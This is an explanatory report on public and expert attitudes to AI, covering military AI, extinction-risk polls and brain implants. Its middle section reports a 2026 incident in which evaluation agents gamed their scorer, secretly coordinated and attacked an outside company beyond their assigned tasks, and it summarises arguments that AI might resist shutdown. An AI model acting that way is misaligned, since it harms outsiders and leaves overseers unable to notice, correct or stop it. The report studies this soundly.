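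The six uses differ in more than lethality and independence. Unlike the drone question, the autonomous weapon question explicitly rules out human involvement, so some of the fall in support may be a reaction to the phrase "without human intervention". Researchers could separate these effects in an experiment by describing the same weapon with and without a human operator, as the Corion experiments did for an office assistant.

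### Why people who see more risk in AI support military AI more

Jungherr and colleagues compared three explanations for why some people support military AI more than others. People might judge it as they judge AI in general, reject it because they think machines should never decide who dies, or judge it by their view of military force. The researchers estimated how support, averaged over the six uses, varied with each attitude when the others stayed the same.

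| One point more on a seven-point scale of ... | Change in support for military AI |
|---|---|
| Belief that AI benefits society | +0.45 |
| Willingness to use military force | +0.17 |
| Belief that AI is risky for society | +0.10 |
| Confidence in the international order | +0.10 |
| Moral opposition to machines that decide who dies | -0.01 |

Moral opposition was almost unrelated to support for military AI as a whole. But in an unplanned follow-up analysis of the autonomous weapon alone, people with stronger moral objections were clearly less supportive. So people who think machines should never decide who dies object to autonomous weapons, but not to AI that studies satellite images.

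People who saw more danger in AI supported military AI slightly more, although the researchers had predicted they would support it less. Someone who gave the highest possible answers about risk would be only 0.6 points more supportive than someone who gave the lowest. The effect also appeared for the autonomous weapon, where one would most expect fear of AI to reduce support.

Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people may reason like governments in an arms race. If AI is powerful enough to be dangerous and rival countries are building it, not having it could seem even more dangerous. Differences between countries partly fit this idea. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia more were more supportive of military AI. Alternatively, a high risk rating may partly reflect a belief that AI matters, since people who follow the subject closely may expect both great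 benefits and great dangers from it. In addition, the risk questions covered unemployment, loss of control over people's lives, manipulation of voters and threats to humanity, but not weapons, so a person could worry about all four and still want a well-equipped army.

Another explanation may be that some respondents agree with most statements put to them, which would make unrelated attitudes rise together. Consistent with this, the researchers' prediction that people with more confidence in the international order would be less supportive also failed, in the same direction and by the same amount. But people who agreed with the statements against lethal autonomy were no more supportive overall, though a habit of agreeing should have raised their support too. Because the survey was run only once and did not ask what people expected rival countries to do, it cannot show which explanation is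 right.

The survey left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, among other countries with recent experience of war or advanced military AI, and opinion there may be different.

### What experts object to

Experts who have given opinions on autonomous weapons differ widely in what they know. In a 2015 comment that Brauner and colleagues cite, the computer scientist Stuart Russell called for an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons to prevent an arms race. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The great majority opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but respondents were less opposed to other military work, especially logistics. The public in the nine countries made much the same distinction five years later.

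One of the main worries among legal scholars and ethicists is that it may be unclear who is responsible when an autonomous weapon kills civilians. If a weapon picks its own target and kills a family, the commander may not have foreseen it, and the programmer may not have known where the weapon would be used. Another objection is that only a person who can understand what killing means should decide to kill. This would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake. Other experts disagree, including the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who has argued that machines might one day follow the laws of war better than soldiers do because they would not panic or want revenge.

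Many of these experts see danger in uses that the public accepts. Research on automation, which Jungherr and colleagues review, suggests that people who supervise a machine lose track of the situation and find it harder to step in. An officer who has seconds to approve each target on a computer's list may approve all of them, so human approval may make little difference. People in the nine countries were nonetheless more comfortable when AI only suggested attacks. News reports said that US air strikes on Iran in 2026 relied on AI to select targets. That year, the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic argued publicly over limits the company wanted to place on military use of its systems.

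International talks have moved much more slowly than the technology. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under a treaty on conventional weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. In 2023 the UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a binding treaty by 2026. The UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 in December 2024 to hold further consultations, with Russia among those opposed. Governments still had no treaty when 2026 began. The Geneva group was due to work out the elements of an agreement before a review conference scheduled for November 2026, but its mandate did not specify whether that agreement would be binding.

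### Why opinion is closer on weapons than on cars

In the German survey, the AI researchers saw much less risk than the public in AI that drives cars, but both groups put AI that determines warfare among the greatest risks. The researchers' view of driverless cars was probably based on a general expectation that the technology would work rather than on safety data, because Waymo's cars had driven only about a million miles without a driver when the survey took place in early 2023. Waymo's later results support that expectation for city streets.

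The public and experts may differ on driverless cars because an engineer may compare the car with the average driver, who makes many mistakes, while a passenger may compare it with being in control. The safety benefit is also statistical, so nobody can identify the particular people who were spared a crash.

Experts and the public have less room to disagree about autonomous weapons than about driverless cars. Weapons kill people even when they work as intended, so confidence in the engineering does little to reassure anyone. They could also kill many people who had no say in the matter, and risks with those features usually produce dread. Much of the objection is moral, and although AI researchers know more than other people about how a targeting system might fail, they have no special knowledge of whether a machine should be allowed to decide who dies.

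Their agreement with the public is therefore weaker evidence of how large the danger is than it seems, since it may come from shared values rather than separate assessments of the facts. Better data could change some minds on both sides. Jungherr and colleagues cite research by Horowitz and Maxey which found that some people oppose autonomous weapons on principle, while others would change their minds if the weapons proved effective. To persuade the second group, the data would have to show how often the weapons struck the wrong people and how often soldiers did so in similar conditions.

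## AI agents that broke out of a test, and fear for human survival

Armies and taxi companies choose to let weapons and cars act alone, but many people also fear that AI will act without permission and that humanity might not survive the result. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI went beyond the limits of a test and attacked another company. By early October, at least five national polls had asked Americans how dangerous AI is.

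### What the agents did, and why

The agents were taking part in ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well AI can exploit flaws in software. Each agent had to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, to prove that it had broken into its target. Some tasks were impossible by mistake.

OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but many found a way to communicate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. Much of this traffic was about how to cheat the evaluation. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Neither company knew of the attack at first, according to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026).

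Two of the three investigators work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. The most common reason the agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it. Other agents were looking for solutions to particular tasks, or for credentials and computing infrastructure to share.

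The attack resulted largely from a mistake by the agents. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the correct flags without completing their tasks. But they expected the scorer to reject flags obtained that way, so they looked for a way around a check that, as far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never put in place. Their reasoning also showed that they recognized the attack as outside their assigned tasks. Greenblatt (2026) notes that they only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

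The incident illustrates safety researchers' main worry well. A system pursues a narrow goal, here a passing score, and harms outsiders because doing so helps it reach that goal. Nothing in this account suggests that the agents were hostile to humans, which may reassure people who picture an AI that hates its makers. The agents also cooperated on a large scale, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Defense One (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, as calling the incident "orders of magnitude larger and more complex" than earlier cases of unintended behavior. In a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she called it "a major warning shot".

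The investigation had limits. OpenAI agreed its scope with the investigators and could remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report notes. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. Because they had too much material to read themselves, they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out part of what drives its behavior.

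Loss of control, in the strict sense, means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The first problem in July was less extreme, in that nobody knew about the attack. It still matters for the fear about human survival, because people can't stop an attack they haven't noticed.

### Polls from before and after the attack

That autumn, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that 63 percent of the 2,064 US adults in a Politico poll from September 13 to 15 saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. Later that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems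 could threaten human survival.

Comparing polls with similar wording from before and after the attack suggests that many opinions hardly changed. A single poll taken afterwards can't show whether the attack made the public more afraid.

| Opinion | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives (Quinnipiac) | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
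| AI is advancing or developing too fast (Pew, then AP-NORC) | 63% (February 2026) | 64% (October 2026) |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, liberals (YouGov) | 42% (2023) | 61% (September 2026) |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, conservatives (YouGov) | 45% (2023) | 44% (September 2026) |

The first row is the cleanest comparison because Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) used the same question in both months. The two-point fall is well within the margin of error.

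The second row compares two pollsters. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) shows that 16 percent were not sure in February, while almost everyone in the October AP-NORC poll chose one of the three speeds, as reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Leaving out the unsure raises Pew's figure to 63 / (63 + 19 + 2) = 75 percent, which would make October look like a fall. If many of the unsure would have said "about right" when pressed, there was little change. Neither reading suggests much of a rise. Most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast before anyone had heard of the attack. An Economist/YouGov poll in May found 71 percent saying so, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

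The third row does show a large rise, but over three years. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives figures for 2023 and September 2026, so liberals may have become more worried at any time in between. Other YouGov results show that this concern can change quickly without an incident of this kind. In April 2023, 46 percent of US adults in a YouGov survey of 20,810 people were concerned about AI ending the human race. That share was down to 37 percent by March 2025 and back up to 43 percent by that June (YouGov, 2025).

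### Why a rise in September could have other causes

Between the attack and the autumn polls, people in the AI industry also issued public warnings. In September a researcher left Anthropic, saying that AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of this within a decade at more than 10 percent. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development, as did Elon Musk. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on September 20, 69 percent of respondents said they had followed the news about AI companies' calls for slower development and more oversight.

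That poll is the best evidence for separating the effect of the attack from that of the warnings, because Reuters/Ipsos had also asked its main question in August, after the attack became public but before the September warnings. The share who said AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September. Each poll has a margin of error of about 3 points, which makes the margin for the difference about 4 points, so the rise could be noise. If the rise was real, it coincided with the warnings. But September's figure was also the highest since the question was first used in March, which is as consistent with a slow upward trend as with a reaction to either event.

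People in Britain also became more worried that month. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* links its findings to a series of warnings that week.

Opinion on other AI issues had also begun to harden before the attack. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, compares two surveys of mostly the same Americans, the first in February and March and the second from June 16 to July 19. Opposition to new data centers in people's own areas rose from 49 to 61 percent, while the share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country stayed at about 40 percent. Midterm elections were due in November, and voters were hearing about AI for reasons unrelated to runaway agents.

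The split between liberals and conservatives is another reason to doubt that the attack itself changed people's minds. If it had, some conservatives should have become more worried too. The two groups may differ in whom they believe. Engagious (2026), a consultancy that tests political messages, found that warnings from Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. President Trump has dismissed such warnings, which may also influence his supporters. In the Politico poll, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, and 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing.

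An experiment could measure the effect of the attack better than any of these polls. Researchers could give a random half of the participants a plain account of the attack and the other half an unrelated article, then ask everyone about human survival. The experiment would need participants who hadn't already heard the news, and by autumn there may have been few of them left.

### Being concerned, naming a probability and picking a top worry

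Quinnipiac's 73 percent and YouGov's 43 percent from June 2025 come from different questions, so the 30-point difference does not show that fear for human survival rose by that much. YouGov asked how concerned people were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", while Quinnipiac asked whether future systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Quinnipiac's wording is much broader because it includes threats that humanity might survive.

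Other wordings make the public look much less worried.

| What the poll asked | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | US adults, September 2026 | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| How great is the risk that advanced AI eventually destroys humanity? | US adults, September 2026 | 63% at least moderate, including 17% "almost certain" |
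| How likely is it that humanity goes extinct because of AI? | US registered voters, May and June 2026 | 27% likely |
| Which three things are most likely to cause human extinction? | Adults in several Western countries | 9% to 16% include AI or robots |
| Which two issues matter most to you? | US registered voters, May and June 2026 | 6% include AI |

The results range from 73 to 6 percent mainly because the questions measure different things. Differences in dates and populations can't explain a gap that large. Answers about concern, like the risk scores in the German survey, combine how likely people think a harm is with how severe it would be. Someone who sees a 1 percent chance that AI kills their grandchildren may be very concerned, as may someone who puts the chance at 60 percent. People can also be concerned about many dangers at once.

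A question about the most likely causes of extinction makes people weigh AI against other dangers. In YouGov's international survey, between 53 and 65 percent of respondents in each country chose nuclear war. People may also be less likely to mention AI when nobody suggests it. In 2024, Rethink Priorities, a research organization, asked about 1,450 British adults to list the three most likely causes of extinction in their own words. An estimated 9 percent of Britons would mention AI, compared with about 17 percent who had chosen it from YouGov's list a year earlier. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI until someone mentions it, or may worry that it sounds silly.

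Probabilities seem more precise, but most people have little practice at giving them. In an earlier US survey by the same organization, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 was about 15 percent, while the most common answer was about 1 percent. Both figures can be correct if many people choose very low numbers and the other answers range up to 100 percent. A headline could give opposite impressions depending on which figure it used. The format of the question also affects the answers. When the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, gave members of the public the odds of familiar rare events as a guide, their median estimate fell from a few percent to less than one in a million.

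#### Believing in extinction without voting on it

In a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument, 27 percent said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, and 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). A quarter of respondents said extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

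From these figures, 27 − 25 = 2 percent of voters, or about 60 people, both thought extinction likely and named AI as a top issue. That is 2 / 27, or about 7 percent, of those who thought extinction likely. Another 6 − 2 = 4 percent of voters named AI but did not think extinction likely, which is 4 / 73, or about 5 percent, of the remaining voters. Voters who expected AI to wipe out humanity were therefore hardly more likely to name it as a top issue than other voters. Because the published figures are rounded, the 7 percent could be anywhere from 4 to 11, but even 11 percent would be low for people who expect human extinction.

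Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives. Voters may also choose issues that they think politicians can do something about soon, such as prices. Some may not have meant "likely" very seriously, since selecting that answer on an online form takes little effort. A voter could rank AI third and still care a great deal about it, so the headline's claim that voters don't care doesn't follow.

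#### Fear of AI, or of people who use it

Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, and 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Some of the 73 percent who were concerned about human survival may therefore have been thinking of misuse, such as a terrorist using AI to design a virus, rather than AI that acts on its own. Quinnipiac asked this only weeks after the METR report, when people had seen an unusually vivid example in the news of agents acting on their own. Three years earlier, the German public and the AI researchers in Brauner's survey had also put criminal misuse first.

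### What experts estimate

Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent within a decade is the most recent and one of the higher ones from a researcher inside a leading AI company. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026), the estimate is about future systems, and he considers current models low-risk. He knows a great deal about how such models behave, but his number is one person's judgment. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave a higher figure over only five years, but they were estimating the chance of catastrophes that could leave almost everyone alive.

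Experts already disagreed widely in older surveys and forecasts. In late 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, within the next hundred years. In 2022, participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had given estimates for extinction alone. The AI specialists put the risk at 3 percent, while the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on short-term questions, put it at 0.38 percent.

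The organizers followed this up in 2023 with *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, which brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly and had them discuss their reasons at length. The concerned group were specialists, and the skeptics were mostly superforecasters. At the end, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 percent, and the skeptics' was 0.12 percent.

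These estimates have different deadlines, so they are easier to compare as yearly risks. If the chance of disaster is *p* over *T* years, and the risk is the same every year, the yearly risk is

*r* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*T*).

| Who made the estimate | Outcome | Estimate | Yearly risk, if constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptical group, 2023 | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 1 in 64,000 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 1 in 20,000 |
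| AI specialists in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 1 in 2,600 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar loss of power within 100 years | 5% | 1 in 2,000 |
| Concerned group, 2023 | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 1 in 350 |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Existential threat realized within ten years | over 10% | over 1 in 95 |

The highest yearly risk is nearly 700 times the lowest. Treating the yearly risk as constant is a simplification, since most people who worry about AI expect the danger to grow as AI becomes more capable. The outcomes also differ, because a permanent loss of human power could leave billions of people alive.

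Wording affects experts' answers too. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause disaster, without giving a deadline, and asked others about disaster caused specifically by human inability to control AI. The median answer was 5 percent to the first question and 10 percent to the second. One person couldn't consistently give both answers, because every disaster caused by uncontrollable AI is also a disaster caused by AI. Different researchers answered each question, but they were assigned at random, so differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the result. Mentioning loss of control probably made researchers picture a particular scenario, which made disaster seem more likely.

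#### Reasons on each side

Researchers who give high estimates usually point out that companies are trying to build systems more capable than people, and that nobody can reliably check what goals such a system has learned. Training rewards whatever scores well, including behavior the developer never wanted. A system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources, because both help it reach the goal. Companies and countries that stop to check risk falling behind their competitors. These researchers see the July attack as a small version of what they expect from more capable systems.

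Skeptics reply that to kill everyone, AI would have to succeed many times against people who can respond. People live in remote places, AI depends on power stations and factories that people run, and governments tend to act once a danger becomes obvious. The skeptics in the 2023 study also thought very powerful AI would take longer to arrive, and wanted strong evidence for a claim so far outside past experience. Skeptics can also cite the July attack, which led to an investigation and new scrutiny while the damage was still limited.

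The disagreement is partly about timing. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group gave a 40 percent chance that AI would have severe negative effects on humanity, such as a collapse in population or wellbeing, and the skeptics gave 30 percent. Many skeptics therefore saw a long-term risk from AI but doubted that disaster would come this century.

Evidence from the next few years may do little to settle the disagreement. Both groups looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best candidates was a finding by an organization such as METR that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected that learning whether this had happened would narrow their 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. The July attack is relevant to whether AI has these abilities, although breaking into another company's servers is different from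 surviving a shutdown.

The forecasters' track records don't settle the disagreement over extinction risk either. In 2022 the tournament's superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6 percent. AI reached that level in July 2025, so both groups had underestimated it, the superforecasters by more. But in 2025 the organizers found that forecasters who had been more accurate in the short term were no more or less worried about extinction than the others.

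### What it could mean for public fear to track the danger

Crash records show that most of the public is wrong about whether driverless or human-driven cars are safer, but there is no such record for human extinction. By the exact version of the rule used for rare car failures, the four years without a catastrophe since the release of ChatGPT are compatible with a yearly risk as high as about 50 percent, which rules out almost none of the experts' views. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that extinction probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy because there are no past cases to learn from. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids using past impacts and a good theory of orbits, but AI forecasters have no equivalent of either.

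The American public's median estimate of about 15 percent falls within the range of expert estimates, but this means little because that range spans more than two orders of magnitude. The public's median is three times the AI researchers' median and below that of the concerned group. Estimates of 0.2 percent or 19 percent would also have fallen within the expert range.

A better test is whether the public and experts respond to the same evidence. If the attack showed that AI agents are harder to contain than people had thought, both groups should become somewhat more worried, however worried they were before. The polls don't show this clearly for the public, and the difference between liberals and conservatives suggests that many people respond to who is delivering the message. Testing experts would require asking the same experts the same question before and after an incident, as Annenberg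 did with the public on data centers.

Companies and outside investigators could record smaller failures, including how often agents act outside their tasks, how long it takes anyone to notice and how quickly people can stop them. Nobody can convert those records into a probability of extinction. But if a company took days to notice such failures one year and minutes the next, skeptics and worried researchers would both have reason to accept that as evidence of improving control. Public fear could then rise and fall with measured results.

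Some policy choices don't depend much on which expert is right about the risk of extinction. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if they slow development, and in the AP-NORC poll about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Engagious found that people supported the safety policies it tested whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A superforecaster who puts the risk of extinction at 0.38 percent could also support such policies, since failures like the one in July do harm even if humanity is never in danger.

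The size of the risk matters much more when deciding whether to stop AI development. Thirty percent of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, while 47 percent wanted them to slow down. When the Politico poll offered a choice between pausing and continuing, 48 percent chose to pause and 31 percent to continue. A long halt could delay new medicines and other benefits, and that delay is much easier to accept if the yearly risk is 1 in 95 than if it is 1 in 64,000.

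## Brain implants and merging with AI

Some people who fear that AI will overtake humanity want humans to merge with it rather than stop it. Merging would require brain implants that connect to a computer, and so far almost all of these have gone to people with paralysis or serious illness. Most Americans approve of the implants for such patients but don't want them in healthy people.

### What the implants do for patients

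A brain-computer interface records brain activity and turns it into commands for a machine. Casey Harrell, who has ALS, a disease that gradually paralyzes the muscles, has electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech. When he tries to say a word, the neurons there still fire in a particular pattern, although his muscles barely respond. Software trained on his earlier attempts to say known sentences converts the pattern into likely speech sounds. A language model then predicts which words those sounds probably form, and a computer reads them aloud.

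*UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Harrell, the patient, has used the implant daily for two years without researchers present, producing 2 million words, and that he works full time. In controlled tests, the system reached 56 words a minute with 99 percent accuracy.

That is an enormous gain for a man who can hardly speak, but it would be no use to someone who can, since people usually talk at about 150 words a minute. Harrell's implant also only sends information out of his brain. AI decodes the signals, but the implant doesn't help him remember more or reason faster.

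Other trials also aim to restore lost abilities. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists one active trial in which people with paralysis control a computer and a robotic arm, another for people with severe speech impairment, and an upcoming one for people with severe vision impairment. Myle reports in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* that the speech trial uses a copy of the patient's voice from before the illness. The German company Cortec has implanted a device in a stroke patient to support his recovery, and he has also used it to control a computer.

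Alexander reports in *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* that the most advanced companies are moving from early feasibility studies to pivotal trials. Feasibility studies test a device in a few patients, while pivotal trials are larger and help regulators decide whether to approve it. A trial in healthy people would be harder to justify, because they would face the risks of brain surgery with no illness to treat. Fully merging with AI would also require a device that sends detailed information into the brain. Today's implants can produce flashes of light or a sense of touch, but they are very far from conveying an idea.

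### Brain chips, gene editing and exoskeletons

In November 2021, Pew asked US adults about three ways to enhance people. One was a surgically implanted chip that would let people process information far more quickly and accurately. Another was a robotic exoskeleton, a powered frame guided by AI that would help manual workers lift heavy objects. The third was gene editing to reduce a baby's risk of serious disease, which doesn't involve AI but is a useful comparison.

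| | Brain chip | Gene editing | Exoskeleton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good idea for society | 13% | 30% | 33% |
| Bad idea for society | 56% | 30% | 24% |
| Not sure | 31% | 39% | 42% |
| No different from other ways people better themselves | 35% | 46% | 62% |
| Favor a medical use | 77% | 71% | 79% |

All three medical uses were popular: using a chip to help paralyzed people move, treating a patient's existing disease, and helping people with physical limitations. When Pew asked about enhancement, 63 percent said widespread use of chips would be "meddling with nature" and would cross a line.

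People liked the idea of thinking faster much more than they liked brain chips. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about possibilities ahead for human enhancement*, 47 percent would be excited about unspecified techniques that let some people process information far more quickly, and 44 percent would be excited about greatly increased strength. Yet more than twice as many people called exoskeletons a good idea as said so about brain chips. The comparison is rough, because being excited about a technique for some people is different from thinking its widespread use is good for society. Still, much of the opposition seems to be to putting a device in the brain.

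Unfamiliarity probably explains more of the doubt about exoskeletons than about brain chips. Among people who had heard at least a little about exoskeletons, 48 percent called them a good idea and 23 percent a bad one, compared with 22 and 26 percent among people who had heard nothing. Even among people who had heard of brain chips, only 19 percent called them a good idea, while 55 percent called them a bad one.

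#### How opinion has changed since 2016

Pew Research Center's *U.S. Public Wary of Biomedical Technologies to 'Enhance' Human Abilities* (2016) reports on a survey of 4,726 US adults about brain chips, gene editing and synthetic blood. Sixty-nine percent were very or somewhat worried about brain chips, and 32 percent would have wanted one. Americans were closely divided on whether these enhancements were meddling with nature. By 2021 the share who wanted a brain chip had fallen to 20 percent.

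Opinion may have hardened between 2016 and 2021, but Pew also changed its description of the chip, from one that gave people a "much improved" ability to concentrate and process information to one that made them "far" quicker and more accurate. In 2016, 47 percent thought synthetic blood was an appropriate use of technology if it raised people to their own physical peak, but only 28 percent did if it took them far above any known human. Answers about brain implants followed the same pattern, so the more ambitious description in 2021 could have lowered support by itself.

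A 2024 YouGov poll found similarly low interest when it asked people in 17 countries and territories whether they would consider getting a chip implanted in their brain if the technology became commercially available. Twenty percent said yes, including 25 percent of men and 15 percent of women. "Consider" is weaker than Pew's "want", and because the question didn't say what the chip would do, some people may have been thinking of a medical device.

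### What an off switch changes

In Pew's 2021 survey, 59 percent of Americans said widespread use of brain chips would be more acceptable if people could turn the effects on and off, and 53 percent said so if no surgery were needed. Someone who strongly opposes the chips could give either answer and still oppose them. The first result therefore doesn't show that six in ten Americans would consider an implant with an off switch, as Vanian (2022) concluded in *Most people say they're cool with having chips implanted in their brains*.

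Support for an off switch shows that people care about control. The switch would let users stop the chip from affecting their thinking, though it would not make the surgery safer. People also wanted limits on exoskeletons, which users can take off. Sixty-eight percent said the devices would be more acceptable if users needed a license, and 59 percent said the same if employers could use them only to improve safety, not productivity.

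### Why people object to brain chips

Pew Research Center's *Public cautious about enhancing cognitive function using computer chip implants* reports what share of Americans expected each of several problems if brain chips became widespread. Some of these problems are realistic threats, to safety or resources, and others are symbolic threats, to human identity or values.

| Expected problem | Share | Kind of threat |
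|---|---|---|
| People would use chips before anyone fully understood the health effects | 78% | Realistic |
| The gap between higher and lower incomes would grow | 57% | Realistic |
| Hackers would often get people's information | 52% | Realistic |
| Most people would feel pressure to get a chip | 60% | Mostly realistic |
| Chips would often cause unwanted changes to the brain | 51% | Either |
| Chips would go too far in eliminating natural differences between people | 70% | Symbolic |

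Pressure to get an implant is mostly a realistic threat because it could affect people's livelihoods. An accountant whose colleagues all have implants might have to get one to keep her job. An unwanted change to the brain could be a realistic threat, such as a bleed that weakens an arm, or a threat to identity, such as a personality change that makes a man feel he is no longer himself.

The table shows what people expect but doesn't measure how much each expectation contributes to their opposition. Religious differences suggest that symbolic threats matter. Among highly religious Americans, 81 percent said brain chips would be meddling with nature and 68 percent called them a bad idea for society. Among the least religious, the figures were 50 and 44 percent. The dangers of surgery and hacking don't depend on a person's religion, so differences in values probably explain much of this gap.

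But opposition is also common among people who are not religious, and many people doubt that chips would help. Only 24 percent thought widespread use would improve people's judgment and decision-making, though 62 percent said chips would probably or definitely make people more productive at work. The high support for treating paralysis is consistent with people weighing risks against benefits, since they accept similar surgery when the patient has much more to gain.

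### Support for banning enhanced humans and hybrids

In its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, the Sentience Institute asks Americans whether they support global bans on several technologies. In late 2021, 63 percent of 1,232 US adults supported a ban on developing "AI-enhanced humans", and 65 percent supported one on "robot-human hybrids" (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022, *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*). In 2023, the figures were 71 and 72 percent, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*.

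Part of this apparent rise may come from combining different surveys. The same 2023 figures put support for a ban on sentient AI at 70 percent, but a later report, *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026), gives 62 percent for that year, up from 58 percent in 2021. The team ran two surveys in 2023, which may explain the difference. If support for the bans on enhanced humans and hybrids also differed by about 8 points between the two, the apparent rise could largely disappear. Support for the ban on sentient AI was 66 percent in 2024, so there is no sign that the public has become much less cautious.

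The percentages also leave out people with no opinion. In 2021, an average of 15 percent chose "no opinion" on the three questions about bans. If that average applies to the question about AI-enhanced humans, about 0.85 × 63 = 54 percent of all respondents supported a ban, including those who only "somewhat" agreed. Pauketat and colleagues note that some people may tend to agree with any survey statement, and on all three questions, agreeing meant supporting a ban.

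The survey defined "robots/AIs" and "sentience", but not "AI-enhanced humans". A respondent might have imagined a soldier with superhuman reflexes, or someone like Harrell, whose implant depends on AI. When Pew asked about implants that help paralyzed people move, only 8 percent opposed them. Support for a ban on "AI-enhanced humans" is therefore weak evidence that people would ban an implant like Harrell's.

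### Why enhancement was more popular in Dubai

A survey of 1,001 Dubai residents seems to contradict the American results. *Acceptance of cybernetic avatars for capability enhancement* (Aymerich-Franch, Taha and colleagues, 2026) asked about sixteen ways to extend human abilities, and majorities welcomed ten. Speaking with people in other languages was the most popular, at 78 percent, followed by new ways of learning or reasoning, at 69 percent. Even extra limbs to improve physical performance had 53 percent support.

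However, the survey was about avatars, which differ from implants in that a person controls a robot or digital figure from outside, without surgery, and can stop at any time. Respondents also said what they would like in their "ideal future society" for Dubai, which invited them to imagine the technology working well, whereas Pew's respondents had to consider hackers, malfunctions and inequality.

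The sample may also have overrepresented people who favor technology, since 85 percent had a fairly or very positive view of robots. The survey was in English, and the researchers set quotas to represent six communities about equally. South Asians were only 17 percent of the sample but make up nearly 60 percent of the population of the United Arab Emirates. Women were half the sample but are 31 percent of Dubai's population. The Dubai Future Foundation, which helped pay for the study, also runs the laboratory where several of the researchers work.

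How researchers recruit people can affect survey results even within one country. In the 2024 AIMS survey, 66 percent of a nationally representative sample supported a ban on sentient AI, compared with 57 percent of a sample from the recruitment platform Prolific.

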